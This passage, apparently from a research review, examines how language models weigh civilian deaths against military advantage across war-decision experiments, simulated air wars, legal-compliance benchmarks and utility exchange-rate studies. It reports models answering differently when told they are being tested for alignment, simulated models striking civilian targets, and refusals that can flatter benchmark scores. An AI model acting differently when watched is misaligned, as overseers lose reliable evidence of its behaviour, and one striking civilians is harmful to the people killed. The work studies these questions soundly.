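A ratio of 4 means the better odds of victory moved the score four times as far as the higher death toll. It is not an exchange rate in lives, because both ranges are open-ended. The ratio also depends on the levels Chupilkin chose. If the low level had been 100 deaths instead of 5,000, the civilian effect would probably have been larger and the ratio smaller for the same model. It therefore makes sense to compare ratios only when they were measured with the same levels.

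The ratio more than doubles from the partner scenario to the spheres-of-influence scenario. Nearly all of that difference comes from the effect of civilian harm, which ranges from 3.9 to 8.6 points, while the effect of victory stays between 20 and 25. Sampling variation can't explain the difference, because with 12,800 answers per scenario it would move an effect by roughly 0.4 points either way. Chupilkin's published standard errors are several times larger because they are calculated as if each scenario's 128 versions were a sample of the wars one could describe. With those errors, the civilian effect in the spheres-of-influence scenario could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points, and all five scenarios might share one ratio. GPT-4o-mini did respond differently to these five texts, but showing that it treats these kinds of war differently would take several texts of each kind.

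Even then, the trade-off could still be stable. The scenarios differ in their facts as well as their wording, and a leader could reasonably accept more deaths in one war than in another. The prompts also appear to contain a mistake. Every prompt, as printed, ends by asking whether to invade Country B, but in the partner scenario Country B is the island asking for help. GPT-4o-mini gave that scenario its highest average score, 43, so it presumably answered the intended question. However, this badly worded scenario also produced the lowest of the five ratios.

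Chupilkin also estimated the effects of victory and civilian deaths separately for scenarios with limited and universal international condemnation. The ratio of the victory effect to the deaths effect was 5.3 when condemnation was limited and 2.9 when it was universal. Condemnation changes neither the forecast of deaths nor the odds of winning, yet it nearly halves the ratio. This is probably because the model's scores cluster near the two ends of the range, so a feature matters most when it can move the answer from one cluster to the other. Under universal condemnation, good odds of victory do this less often. If so, the ratio depends partly on how close the typical scenario is to switching clusters, as well as on how the model weighs victory against lives. High domestic support made both victory and civilian deaths matter much more, but raised the ratio only from 3.5 to 4.3.

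Domestic support and condemnation both outweighed civilian deaths. High domestic support added 25.6 points, more than a high chance of victory, and universal condemnation took off 8.9. Of the four costs in the study, civilian deaths had the smallest effect, behind condemnation, military deaths and economic damage. The result shows that tens of thousands of answers can be fairly orderly even when civilian deaths have little influence on them. It doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini would misapply the proportionality rule to an air strike, because political gains can matter in a decision to go to war but don't count under that rule.

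### The ratio in other models

Chupilkin ran the spheres-of-influence scenario on four more models. In a new version of the paper from November 2025, Chupilkin tested six models on a simpler prompt that gives no reason for the war, describes features only as high or low, and separates the attacker's own civilians from foreign ones. Each model answered each of 128 versions of the prompt ten times. The table uses foreign civilians for the November results, and the ratios again come from dividing the published effects.

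| Model | Version | Effect of high chance of victory | Effect of high civilian deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | July 2025 | +1.6 | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | July 2025 | +3.9 | −5.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | July 2025 | −7.7 | −2.3 | none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | July 2025 | +9.4 | −5.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | +2.8 | −1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | November 2025 | +19.3 | −7.9 | 2.5 |
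| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | +5.7 | −2.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | +6.8 | −6.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | November 2025 | +20.7 | −7.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | November 2025 | +20.5 | −8.7 | 2.4 |

Chupilkin stresses in both versions of the paper how consistent the models are. The November ranking of features supports this, with an average correlation between models of 0.78. The trade-off between victory and civilian deaths was much less consistent. On the same July scenario, the ratio was 0.7 for Claude Haiku 3.0 and 6.3 for GPT-4o-mini, and better odds of victory made Claude Sonnet 3.5 less willing to invade, which Chupilkin suspects is because it struggled with the scenario. GPT-4o's ratio of 3.8 means little because its average score was 2.1 out of 100 and its civilian effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

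The November ratios are closer together, between 1.1 and 2.6. The prompt changed along with the models, so this doesn't show that newer models give civilians more weight. A "high" death toll could mean far more than 10,000 and a "low" one could mean almost none, so the ratio would probably be smaller even for the same model. But the ratio for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model in both versions, rose from 1.8 to 2.6. The ratio also depends on which civilians are counted. High casualties among the attacker's own civilians lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 4.5 points, about twice the effect of foreign casualties. Using that figure would cut its ratio from 2.4 to 1.3.

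Chupilkin then added one sentence giving GPT-5 a reason for the war. The average score rose from under 3 with no reason to 19.8 for preventing mass atrocities and 19.3 for defending a treaty ally, but was only 2.7 for securing strategic interests. The ratio changed far less than the scores. It was 1.7 with no reason, 1.5 for preventing atrocities, 1.6 for strategic interests, 2.3 for removing a nuclear threat and 2.7 for defending the ally. A model can thus become several times more willing to fight without much change in how it weighs victory against civilian deaths, so the average score alone is a poor measure of the trade-off.

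The difference between the humanitarian war and the defence of an ally is larger than the published errors would easily explain, and it makes sense, since civilian deaths defeat the purpose of a war to protect civilians. But GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse, with an above-average humanitarian ratio and the lowest ratio of the five for helping a partner. The comparison is loose because the scenarios were not identical, but it does not support the idea that models share a stable ranking of which wars justify more civilian deaths.

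The November version also comes close to measuring a threshold. Chupilkin varied the number of foreign civilian deaths, set every other feature to favour war, and asked each question ten times. GPT-5 mini's average score fell as deaths increased and reached zero at 100,000. GPT-5's scores were too low to distinguish from zero at any number of deaths. The chance of victory was always high, so even GPT-5 mini's answers can't show how many more deaths it would accept for better odds.

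### One added sentence about testing

All of these models now have successors. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, repeated the experiment on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This time the model plays the leader of a country that is considering a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Five features (the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost) are each low or high, which gives 32 versions. Chupilkin ran each version ten times per model, then repeated all the runs with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top. Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human goals.

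That sentence reduced the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 26.8 to almost zero. Because the scores also varied much less, Chupilkin expressed each effect in standard deviations of the model's own scores. Without the sentence, a high chance of success moved the score by 1.14 standard deviations and high civilian casualties by 0.81, a ratio of 1.4. With it, the figures were 0.79 and 0.88, a ratio of 0.9. The chance of success was the most influential feature for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but for only eight with it. Civilian casualties mattered most for the other twelve.

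When models knew someone was checking, the relative weight they gave to civilian casualties hardly changed on average, rising for twelve models and falling for eight. Instead, the models mostly became less responsive to the reasons for going to war. The effects of success and domestic support each fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and military deaths and economic cost also lost influence.

Of the results on war decisions, this is the strongest evidence against a stable trade-off, because the facts of the war were identical in both conditions. However, the added sentence may work partly as an instruction, since a model that reads it may infer that the user wants a cautious answer. Chupilkin accepts that the experiment can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values", and doesn't claim that any model was being deceptive. Either way, a laboratory's questionnaire may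 look like a test of values while a planner's request does not, so the two could produce different thresholds from the same model. How far apart those thresholds would be in civilian deaths is unknown, because the prompts contained no numbers.

### Rising harm in a simulated air war

In Drinkall's simulations, models choose targets during a war, which is closer to the proportionality rule. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since replaced by newer models. The war begins when the fictional country of Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland, and four other countries have to decide how to respond. The models' strikes on civilian and dual-use targets averaged 16.5 expected deaths in turns 1 to 4, 20.5 in turns 5 to 9 and 27.7 in the last five turns. Llama 3.1's average started at 24.9, dipped slightly in the middle turns and ended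 at 37.4, the highest of the three models. GPT-4o's average rose from 13.4 to 21.4 by the middle turns and then stayed about the same.

The menu of actions gave the models no death tolls. It described a strike on a railway station as disabling a rail hub and delaying equipment and passengers. The station's 30 expected deaths appear only in Drinkall's scoring, which drew on the deadliest recorded attacks. A model's choice of the station therefore doesn't show that it would accept 30 deaths, or any other specific number.

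The increase may also come from models choosing different kinds of target. The available dual-use targets average 14 expected deaths and the purely civilian ones 136. If models chose evenly within each group, raising the civilian share of these strikes from 2 to 11 per cent would produce the whole rise from 16.5 to 27.7. Something like this probably happened, because the chance that a simulation included a strike on a civilian target in any given turn rose from 2.5 per cent early on to 25.3 per cent late. Much of the apparent growth in tolerance may therefore be models increasingly breaking the rule of distinction.

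Even if the models had struck only lawful targets and expected deaths had still risen, the exchange rate could have stayed the same. A commander with a constant rate would accept more deaths to hit larger rocket stores that came into range later in the war, for instance. Drinkall's measure leaves out military advantage, so it can't show whether the late targets were worth more, the countries were retaliating, or the models had become less careful. A researcher could separate these explanations by offering the same strike, with the same stated deaths and advantage, on turn 2 and again on turn 12.

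Llama 3.1 attacked a civilian target at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Region (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East) had little effect compared with the choice of model.

### Legal compliance and explicit reasoning

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the law when planning an engagement. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models for a course of action. The scenarios involve legal difficulties such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Three experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, which three language models used to mark the plans. For proportionality, the checklist uses past cases to compare the expected advantage with the anticipated harm.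 Unlike the 519 questions in *ARMOR 2025*, which are directly about the rules, the *WARBENCH* scenarios require the model to identify the legal problem without being asked about it.

When a rule applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92.0 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 per cent. Three large models with downloadable weights scored between 75 and 83 per cent, and three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 39 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, the largest share, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. Li and colleagues think most violations happened because the model failed to identify a rule, since the models that named more of the applicable rules also broke fewer. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The strongest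 models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed.

A compliance score gives little information about a model's threshold. If the checklist for some attack allows up to twelve expected deaths, a model that would stop at one and a model that would stop at eleven both pass. The figure of 38 per cent is a share of violations, not of the cases in which proportionality was at issue, so it does not show how often models get proportionality wrong.

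Refusals also make the models harder to compare. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent. All three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. If the refused scenarios were also the legally difficult ones, the scores on the rest make the models that refused most look better than they are.

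The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models under test, so each helped to judge its own work. To check the judging, Li and colleagues compared five models' verdicts with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. On average, the models agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time when they had the checklists and 71 per cent when they didn't. The 71 per cent figure is perhaps the most relevant one in *WARBENCH* to an implicit trade-off, because the models were relying on their own judgement of what the law allows.

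The models made mistakes in both directions. The published percentages imply that the sample contained 13 lawful decisions and 14 unlawful ones. Without a checklist, the average model flagged two or three of the lawful decisions as unlawful and missed about five of the unlawful ones. The sample is small and covers every kind of violation, but the results don't suggest that current models are simply overcautious.

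Five of the nine models have an extended reasoning mode. Using it raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with gains ranging from 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 for Qwen3.5-397B. The four large models already committed few violations, so even a gain of a few points eliminated between a quarter and a third of them. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, reasoning eliminated only about 6 per cent of violations.

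When they reasoned, the models were more likely to write out a legal check before recommending a strike, such as whether the target was a protected site or the harm was proportionate. They could have complied more often because they accepted fewer civilian deaths for the same advantage, or because they noticed a hospital they would otherwise have missed. The scores for tactical quality slightly favour the second explanation. They rose by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas plans that gave up military advantage to save lives might be expected to score lower. The scale covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of one's own troops, so it is only a rough guide to the advantage a plan would bring.

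## Exchange rates fitted from pairwise choices, and the dispute over them

None of the simulated wars shows how many lives a model would give up for something else. The best-known attempt to calculate such a number is *Utility Engineering*, a paper released in February 2025 by Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. It reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The lives were those of people with terminal illnesses, not casualties of war, but the same method could in principle give an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage. The dispute over the paper also shows how easily such a rate can change.

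### From choices to utilities

The method starts with a list of outcomes, each a short sentence such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Mazeika and colleagues presented two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each pair 20 times, ten in each order. Their main list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs, so they used only 8,965, which gave about 179,000 answers per model. A program chose the pairs as it went along, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value and that it had rarely compared.

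As in Huang's yes/no dilemmas, the position of an option affects the answer. When they have no clear preference, GPT-4o tends to pick option A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick option B. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that picking the same letter in both orders indicates indifference when the question doesn't offer indifference as an answer. Averaging the two orders counts "always A" as a 50 per cent preference for each option, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better.

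That is plausible, but a model that slightly prefers the car would also come out at 50 per cent if its preference were too weak to overcome its habit of picking A. This loss of precision when preferences are weak is a problem for measuring exchange rates, because an exchange rate is the point at which two outcomes are equally good.

The next step turns these percentages into *utilities*, numbers that are higher for outcomes the model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues use a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a fixed number, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. On each occasion the chooser in effect draws one value from each curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is then:

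P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is about 84 per cent. Suppose *x* has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and *y* has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6 and the combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the distance is 0.6 and the model should choose *x* about 73 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the means and standard deviations of all 500 outcomes together until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

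Only differences between utilities affect the predictions. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, so a utility of zero has no special meaning, and a positive utility doesn't show that the model thinks an outcome is good.

### From utilities to an exchange rate

For exchange rates, the outcomes are quantities of some good, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 people from a country saved from terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues draw a logarithmic curve through the fitted utilities of each good:

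U(N) = *a* · ln N + *b*

Here *b* is the utility of a single unit, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and *a* is how steeply utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity. Like the approval curve, this one assumes that equal ratios have equal effects. Mazeika and colleagues report that it often fits very well, and they drop any good for which the mean squared error is above 0.05.

To find how many lives from country P are worth a given number from country Q, one sets the two curves equal and solves for N_P:

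*a*_P · ln N_P + *b*_P = *a*_Q · ln N_Q + *b*_Q

N_P = e^((*b*_Q − *b*_P)/*a*_P) × N_Q^(*a*_Q/*a*_P)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on N_Q is 1 and the rate is the same at every quantity; otherwise, the rate changes with quantity. In the invented example below, *b* is 0 for P and 0.8 for Q, and the slope for P is 0.5. The slope for Q is also 0.5 in the middle column but 0.4 in the last.

| Lives saved in Q | P lives per Q life, equal slopes | P lives per Q life, unequal slopes |
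|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

With unequal slopes, the model seems to value a person from Q five times as much as a person from P when one life is at stake, and slightly less when 10,000 are. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparisons of P to Q and Q to P so that the two answers are reciprocal, then report one number per pair of countries. Without the two slopes, a reader can't tell whether "ten to one" holds at every quantity or only some.

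The formula also magnifies small errors because the difference in utility is in the exponent. Utilities run from about −3 to 3, and with a slope of 0.5, a shift of 0.35 in one country's utilities doubles the exchange rate. Flatter curves magnify errors more. A rate of 7,000 to 1 requires a utility gap of 4.4 when the slope is 0.5, but only 0.9 when it is 0.1. A very large exchange rate may therefore come from a model whose choices hardly depend on the number of people, rather than from one that values one group's lives far less than another's.

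The fitted utilities contain some noise. A critic who ran the published code found that it sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000, which no model would choose if asked directly. The first author replied that such errors are expected with noisy data and a limited number of comparisons, and that comparing every pair puts nearly all the sums in the right order. This is more reassuring about the ranking than about the exchange rates, because the exponent magnifies small errors.

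### Rising coherence and unequal lives

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the more capable ones made more coherent choices. They measured scale by score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rather than by model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities of more capable models were also better at predicting comparisons left out of the fit. They predicted the preferred outcome 92 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random.

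These results are hard to dismiss, because a model comparing 500 unrelated outcomes, from kayaks to asteroid impacts, has many chances to contradict itself, and the better models seldom did. Whether this consistency amounts to having values is a separate question. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a stable exchange rate, because a model's rankings can be free of cycles under each of two wordings and still imply different rates.

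GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country attracted the most attention. From most to least valued, the order was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the same method, one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues write that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright, so they regard these rates as implicit values that appear only in a large set of choices.

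They also checked whether the utilities stayed similar when the questions changed in ways that shouldn't matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, asked which option the model "would select" instead of which it "preferred", and placed the questions inside long records of software work. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

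A high correlation across many outcomes is weaker evidence for the exchange rates than it appears. If a new wording shifted the fitted value of American lives by half a point and left the values for kayaks, elections and asteroids unchanged, the correlation would barely change, but with a slope of 0.5, the exchange rate would change by a factor of 2.7.

### The objection to the wording

One critic reran the experiment and argued that the models were answering a different question from the one the paper assumed. The prompt has the model choose which of two observations about the world it would prefer, without saying that choosing one group means the other group dies. A model could take this as choosing the more welcome of two pieces of news, in which case its answer doesn't trade one group's lives for another's.

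The critic started from a test in which GPT-4o-mini had to choose between saving one Muslim from a terminal illness and receiving $30. It picked the money 68 per cent of the time when that was option B. Its explanation cited the money's tangible benefit, with no indication that the patient would then die. When the options were reversed, it nearly always chose to save the patient. The first author ran the same prompt, found that the model chose to save the patient more than 95 per cent of the time, and pointed out that models tend to rationalise their choices afterwards. When the critic repeated the test, the model's probabilities switched between about 60 per cent for the money and about 90 per cent for saving the patient, sometimes staying in one state for several requests. Repeating a prompt many times within a few minutes may therefore understate how much the answers vary.

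Not much hangs on the $30, since sums of money ended up near the bottom of the ranking anyway. The more important test was a new wording that spelled out the cost of each choice. The original question might offer 600 Christians saved or 500 Muslims saved. In the new version, option A was that 600 Christians are saved *and* 500 Muslims die, and option B was the reverse. The critic ran the whole procedure both ways on GPT-4o:

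| Value of one life | Original wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The fitted rate was 6.2 American lives per Japanese life with the original wording and 1.7 with the clearer one. The ratio between the top and bottom countries in the table, Nigeria and the United States, fell from about 12 to about 2. The order of the countries and religions did not change. Given the noise, the critic doubted that the remaining differences could be distinguished from equality, and concluded that the rankings might carry over between wordings but the sizes of the rates did not.

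The critic also argued that unequal answers to the original question could have a harmless explanation. News that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is plainly good, because malaria is common in Nigeria and only the recovery is surprising. News that an American has recovered is more ambiguous, because it suggests that the disease may be spreading in the United States. A sensible person could prefer the first news without thinking that a Nigerian's life is worth more. The first author replied that the experiment specified terminal illness, which exists everywhere. That weakens the example, though a model might still draw different conclusions about hospitals or poverty from a recovery in Lagos than from one in Boston.

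A second critic objected to the phrase "willing to trade off". Most readers would take it to mean, for instance, that GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person if asked for advice in a military conflict. The experiment never put the model in that position, and the critic thought the results were very little evidence of what it would do there. This may be the more serious of the two objections for anyone interested in the proportionality rule, because a clearer question can fix an ambiguity but still only tests the model's answers to a questionnaire.

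### The reply and what became of it

The first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and conceded that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. He wouldn't expect the same utilities from prompts that say the options are exclusive, because those prompts describe a different pair of worlds. He agreed that the models contain no single utility function. He also reported that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people. On this view, a model's evaluations depend on how much computation it can use to answer the question.

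He later argued that the terminal-illness question did imply exclusivity after all, because one version described people "who would otherwise die". The critic replied that the published analysis code seemed to load results from a version without that phrase. The author had already said that adding the phrase made little difference to the utilities.

The ten-to-one figure is doubtful whichever side is right about the phrase. If the original question already made the options exclusive, then the critic's version means the same thing, and rewording alone cut the rate from 6.2 to 1.7, which is a large framing effect. If the original question did not make them exclusive, its answers aren't trades between lives, and 1.7 is the better estimate. The clearer version may have its own bias, since mentioning deaths on both sides may push a model toward answers that look even-handed, but a war planner's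 question would mention deaths too.

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, later in 2025. The published version moves the exchange rates from the main text to an appendix and keeps the claim about ten American lives. In it, Mazeika and colleagues also add a limitation close to the critic's point. The prompts set no shared baseline, so each model's answers can reflect a different one. For example, a model may put little value on news of a cancer cure if its answers presuppose that cancer has already been cured. The researchers say they found little distortion from this in practice.

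The published version does not include the promised results on reasoning, so the claim that reasoning brings the rates closer to 1 rests on the author's remark, with no figures, list of models or error margins. Some readers have since treated the remark as proof that the bias disappears in reasoning models, but he said only that the rates move closer to 1. This gap matters more for targeting than the argument over exclusivity does, because a model that advises on a strike will probably reason first, and nobody has published exchange rates measured after reasoning.

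### Reruns on newer models

In October 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to about ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared groups by race, sex, religion and immigration status. Most of the models' choices implied a far lower value for white people's lives than for those of other racial groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that one Black person was worth about eight white people and one South Asian about eighteen. For GPT-5, the implied values of all the non-white groups were almost equal, at about twenty times the value for white people, and results were similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1. Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to equality across race and sex.

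The differences by sex were smaller and less uniform. All the models favored saving women over men, but a man was worth about two-thirds of a woman for Claude Haiku 4.5 and less than a quarter of a woman for GPT-5 Mini.

The immigration results accidentally test framing, because the list of groups included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the groups and "illegal aliens" lowest except for agents of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. In GPT-5's fitted exchange rates, a legal immigrant was worth 33 ICE agents and an "illegal alien" about three. An "undocumented immigrant" was worth about as much as a legal one, so changing the name changed the value of a life by a factor of roughly eleven.

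A model may take "illegal alien" as a clue to the asker's politics, or it may have learned that the phrase appears in hostile texts. In either case, the fitted exchange rate would not measure how much the model values the people themselves. Word choice could have the same effect in a description of a strike, for example "militants" instead of "fighters", or "human shields" instead of "residents".

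The rerun also counts against the finding in *Utility Engineering* that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. The newer models disagreed even about whether to value immigrants or native-born Americans more. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued an undocumented immigrant at more than 40 native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued a native-born American at more than four skilled immigrants. The finding may still hold on average, because models can agree broadly over hundreds of outcomes and disagree sharply about a few, but it gives no reason to expect two capable models to share an exchange rate.

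The rerun kept the question about saving people from terminal illness, so the objection about exclusivity also applies to it. The sizes of its ratios deserve little trust, particularly the largest, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's figure of about 7,000 ICE agents for one undocumented immigrant. A flat curve can produce a ratio that large from a modest gap in utility.

Two papers from June 2026 take the method further. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examines the effect of changing a model's deployment context, the setting in which it is used. Context changed models' order of preference among countries. To test whether exchange rates also move, the paper applies the Thurstonian method to 50 outcomes, including one death averted or one year of life added in each of seven regions. Its subtitle gives the general conclusion that context "reshapes" models' preferences and values. This need not contradict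 the earlier finding that software records left the utilities unchanged, since code has no bearing on whose life to save, while a role such as government adviser might.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether the utilities predict anything besides more answers to the same kind of question. It fits 28 sets of utilities, each of which predicts choices left out of the fitting with more than 85 per cent accuracy. The models then do tasks framed as a competition in which a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if their entry wins. Each task has two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third, and judges compare the resulting work in 8,400 pairs. If the utilities worked as motives, the top-third version should tend to produce better entries. The paper reports that the utilities failed to act as incentives,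 and calls this a "utility-behavior gap".

Mazeika and colleagues had offered more encouraging evidence. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But the questions were hypothetical, so the answers were still only stated preferences. The competition comes closer to testing behaviour, though working harder for a prize is not the same as choosing a target. Together, the two results suggest that a fitted exchange rate is a fair guide to how a model will answer similar questions, but it is doubtful whether it predicts how the model will act.

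### What a military version would need

To measure how a model weighs civilian harm against military advantage, a researcher would first have to rewrite the outcomes as complete situations. Offering "100 rockets are destroyed" against "eight civilians survive" would repeat the fault in the terminal-illness question, since both could be true. The choice should instead be between an attack that destroys the rockets and kills eight civilians, and no attack, which leaves the rockets in place and the civilians alive. The deaths must also result from the attack, because a model's choice about which patients to rescue gives little idea of how many bystanders it would accept killing.

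Because the utilities have no natural zero, a ranking of attacks from best to worst doesn't show which of them the model would approve. Including "no attack" in the ranking does, since the model would approve the attacks that rank above it. This also fixes the baseline that the original prompts left open.

If the gain from destroying *R* rockets follows one logarithmic curve and the loss from *D* deaths follows another, the threshold is where they meet:

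*D* = e^((*b*_R − *b*_D)/*a*_D) × *R*^(*a*_R/*a*_D)

This has the same form as the threshold from the approval curve, so a researcher could estimate it both ways and see whether the estimates agree. The formula assumes that a death counts equally whatever the target, which would need checking. It also works only when the military advantage can be counted in units, which rules out a commander's rank.

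Some legal rules don't fit on a utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an absolute prohibition can be expressed only with infinite values. A model that refuses to target civilians, whatever the gain, is following the rule of distinction, which is such a prohibition. Researchers would have to exclude these cases from the data, because including them will distort the curves for everything else.

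The question is also unsuitable, because a model may prefer a world without an attack and still correctly judge that the attack would be lawful. Asking which of two attacks causes harm that is harder to justify by its military advantage would be closer to the proportionality rule, and the Thurstonian model could handle the answers in the same way. The study would then have to repeat the procedure in several wordings, with reasoning switched on, and publish both slopes and an interval for the rate. The Japanese–American rate gives reason to fear that the threshold for the rocket store would vary with the wording. If it were eight deaths in one wording and thirty in another, the average would not be worth reporting.

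## How wording, order and nationality change the answer

If a new wording moves the threshold for the rocket store from eight deaths to thirty, the two answers conflict only if both wordings describe the same attack. Many rewordings also change the facts of the attack. The law helps to distinguish these cases because it determines which facts affect whether the harm is excessive.

### One strike in several wordings

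Suppose an enemy keeps 100 rockets on the ground floor of an apartment block with 100 residents. The rockets are certainly there, a strike tonight would destroy them all and kill an expected six residents, and no other weapon, hour or method would kill fewer. The prompt asks whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A respondent who accepts 0.08 deaths per rocket has a threshold of eight, and so approves. The researcher then changes one thing at a time:

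| Change to the prompt | Legally relevant? | Verdict of a consistent respondent |
|---|---|---|
| "Not excessive" comes before "excessive" in the list of answers | No | Approve |
| The attacker and the victims swap nationalities | No | Approve |
| "Six residents will die" becomes "94 residents will survive" | No | Approve |
| The strike will go ahead unless the respondent cancels it | No | Let it go ahead |
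| The chance that the rockets are there falls to 60 per cent | Yes | Reject |
| A smaller bomb would destroy the rockets and kill two residents | Yes | Reject |

Doubt about the rockets reduces the expected advantage to 60 rockets, which at 0.08 deaths per rocket gives a threshold of 4.8 deaths. A respondent with a constant exchange rate must therefore reject the strike at six deaths, and a model that ignored the doubt would be making a mistake. The smaller bomb also justifies rejecting the strike, but on grounds of precaution rather than proportionality.

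A model's answer may change if the strike is the default, going ahead unless someone cancels it. This makes no legal difference, because Article 57 applies the same standard to launching an attack and to cancelling one. *OMIT the Action* (2026) measures the effect of defaults in yes/no dilemmas by reversing what happens if nobody acts. In one of its procedures, the model judges the reversed version as a new case before giving a final answer to the original.

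Some changes to a prompt are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Lawyers disagree about how much danger a commander must accept for his own soldiers, so a model whose answers allow more civilian deaths when the pilot faces air defences may be following one reasonable reading of the law. Country names are irrelevant in themselves, but a model might infer from the attacker's name how accurate its bombs are. Stating the accuracy in the prompt should rule out that explanation.

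### Wording and order

Nobody appears to have tested how wording and order affect models' answers to proportionality cases, so the best evidence comes from civilian dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, then altered only the presentation. Llama 3.1 70B, the steadiest of the four models in this test, changed 20 per cent of its answers when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Reversing the order of the options changed 19 per cent, and turning the final instruction into a question changed 11 per cent. For Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, reversing the order changed 78 per cent, so it was mostly choosing by position.

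Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6 per cent of scenarios. Occasional changes are enough to produce a figure this low. A model with a one-in-eight chance of changing its answer in each new version would give the same answer to all 16 only about 13 per cent of the time. Some of the changes were probably sampling variation, because the software drew words at random, but the comparison has no baseline from running the original prompt twice to show how many. The models are old by now, but Huang found a similar inconsistency in the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

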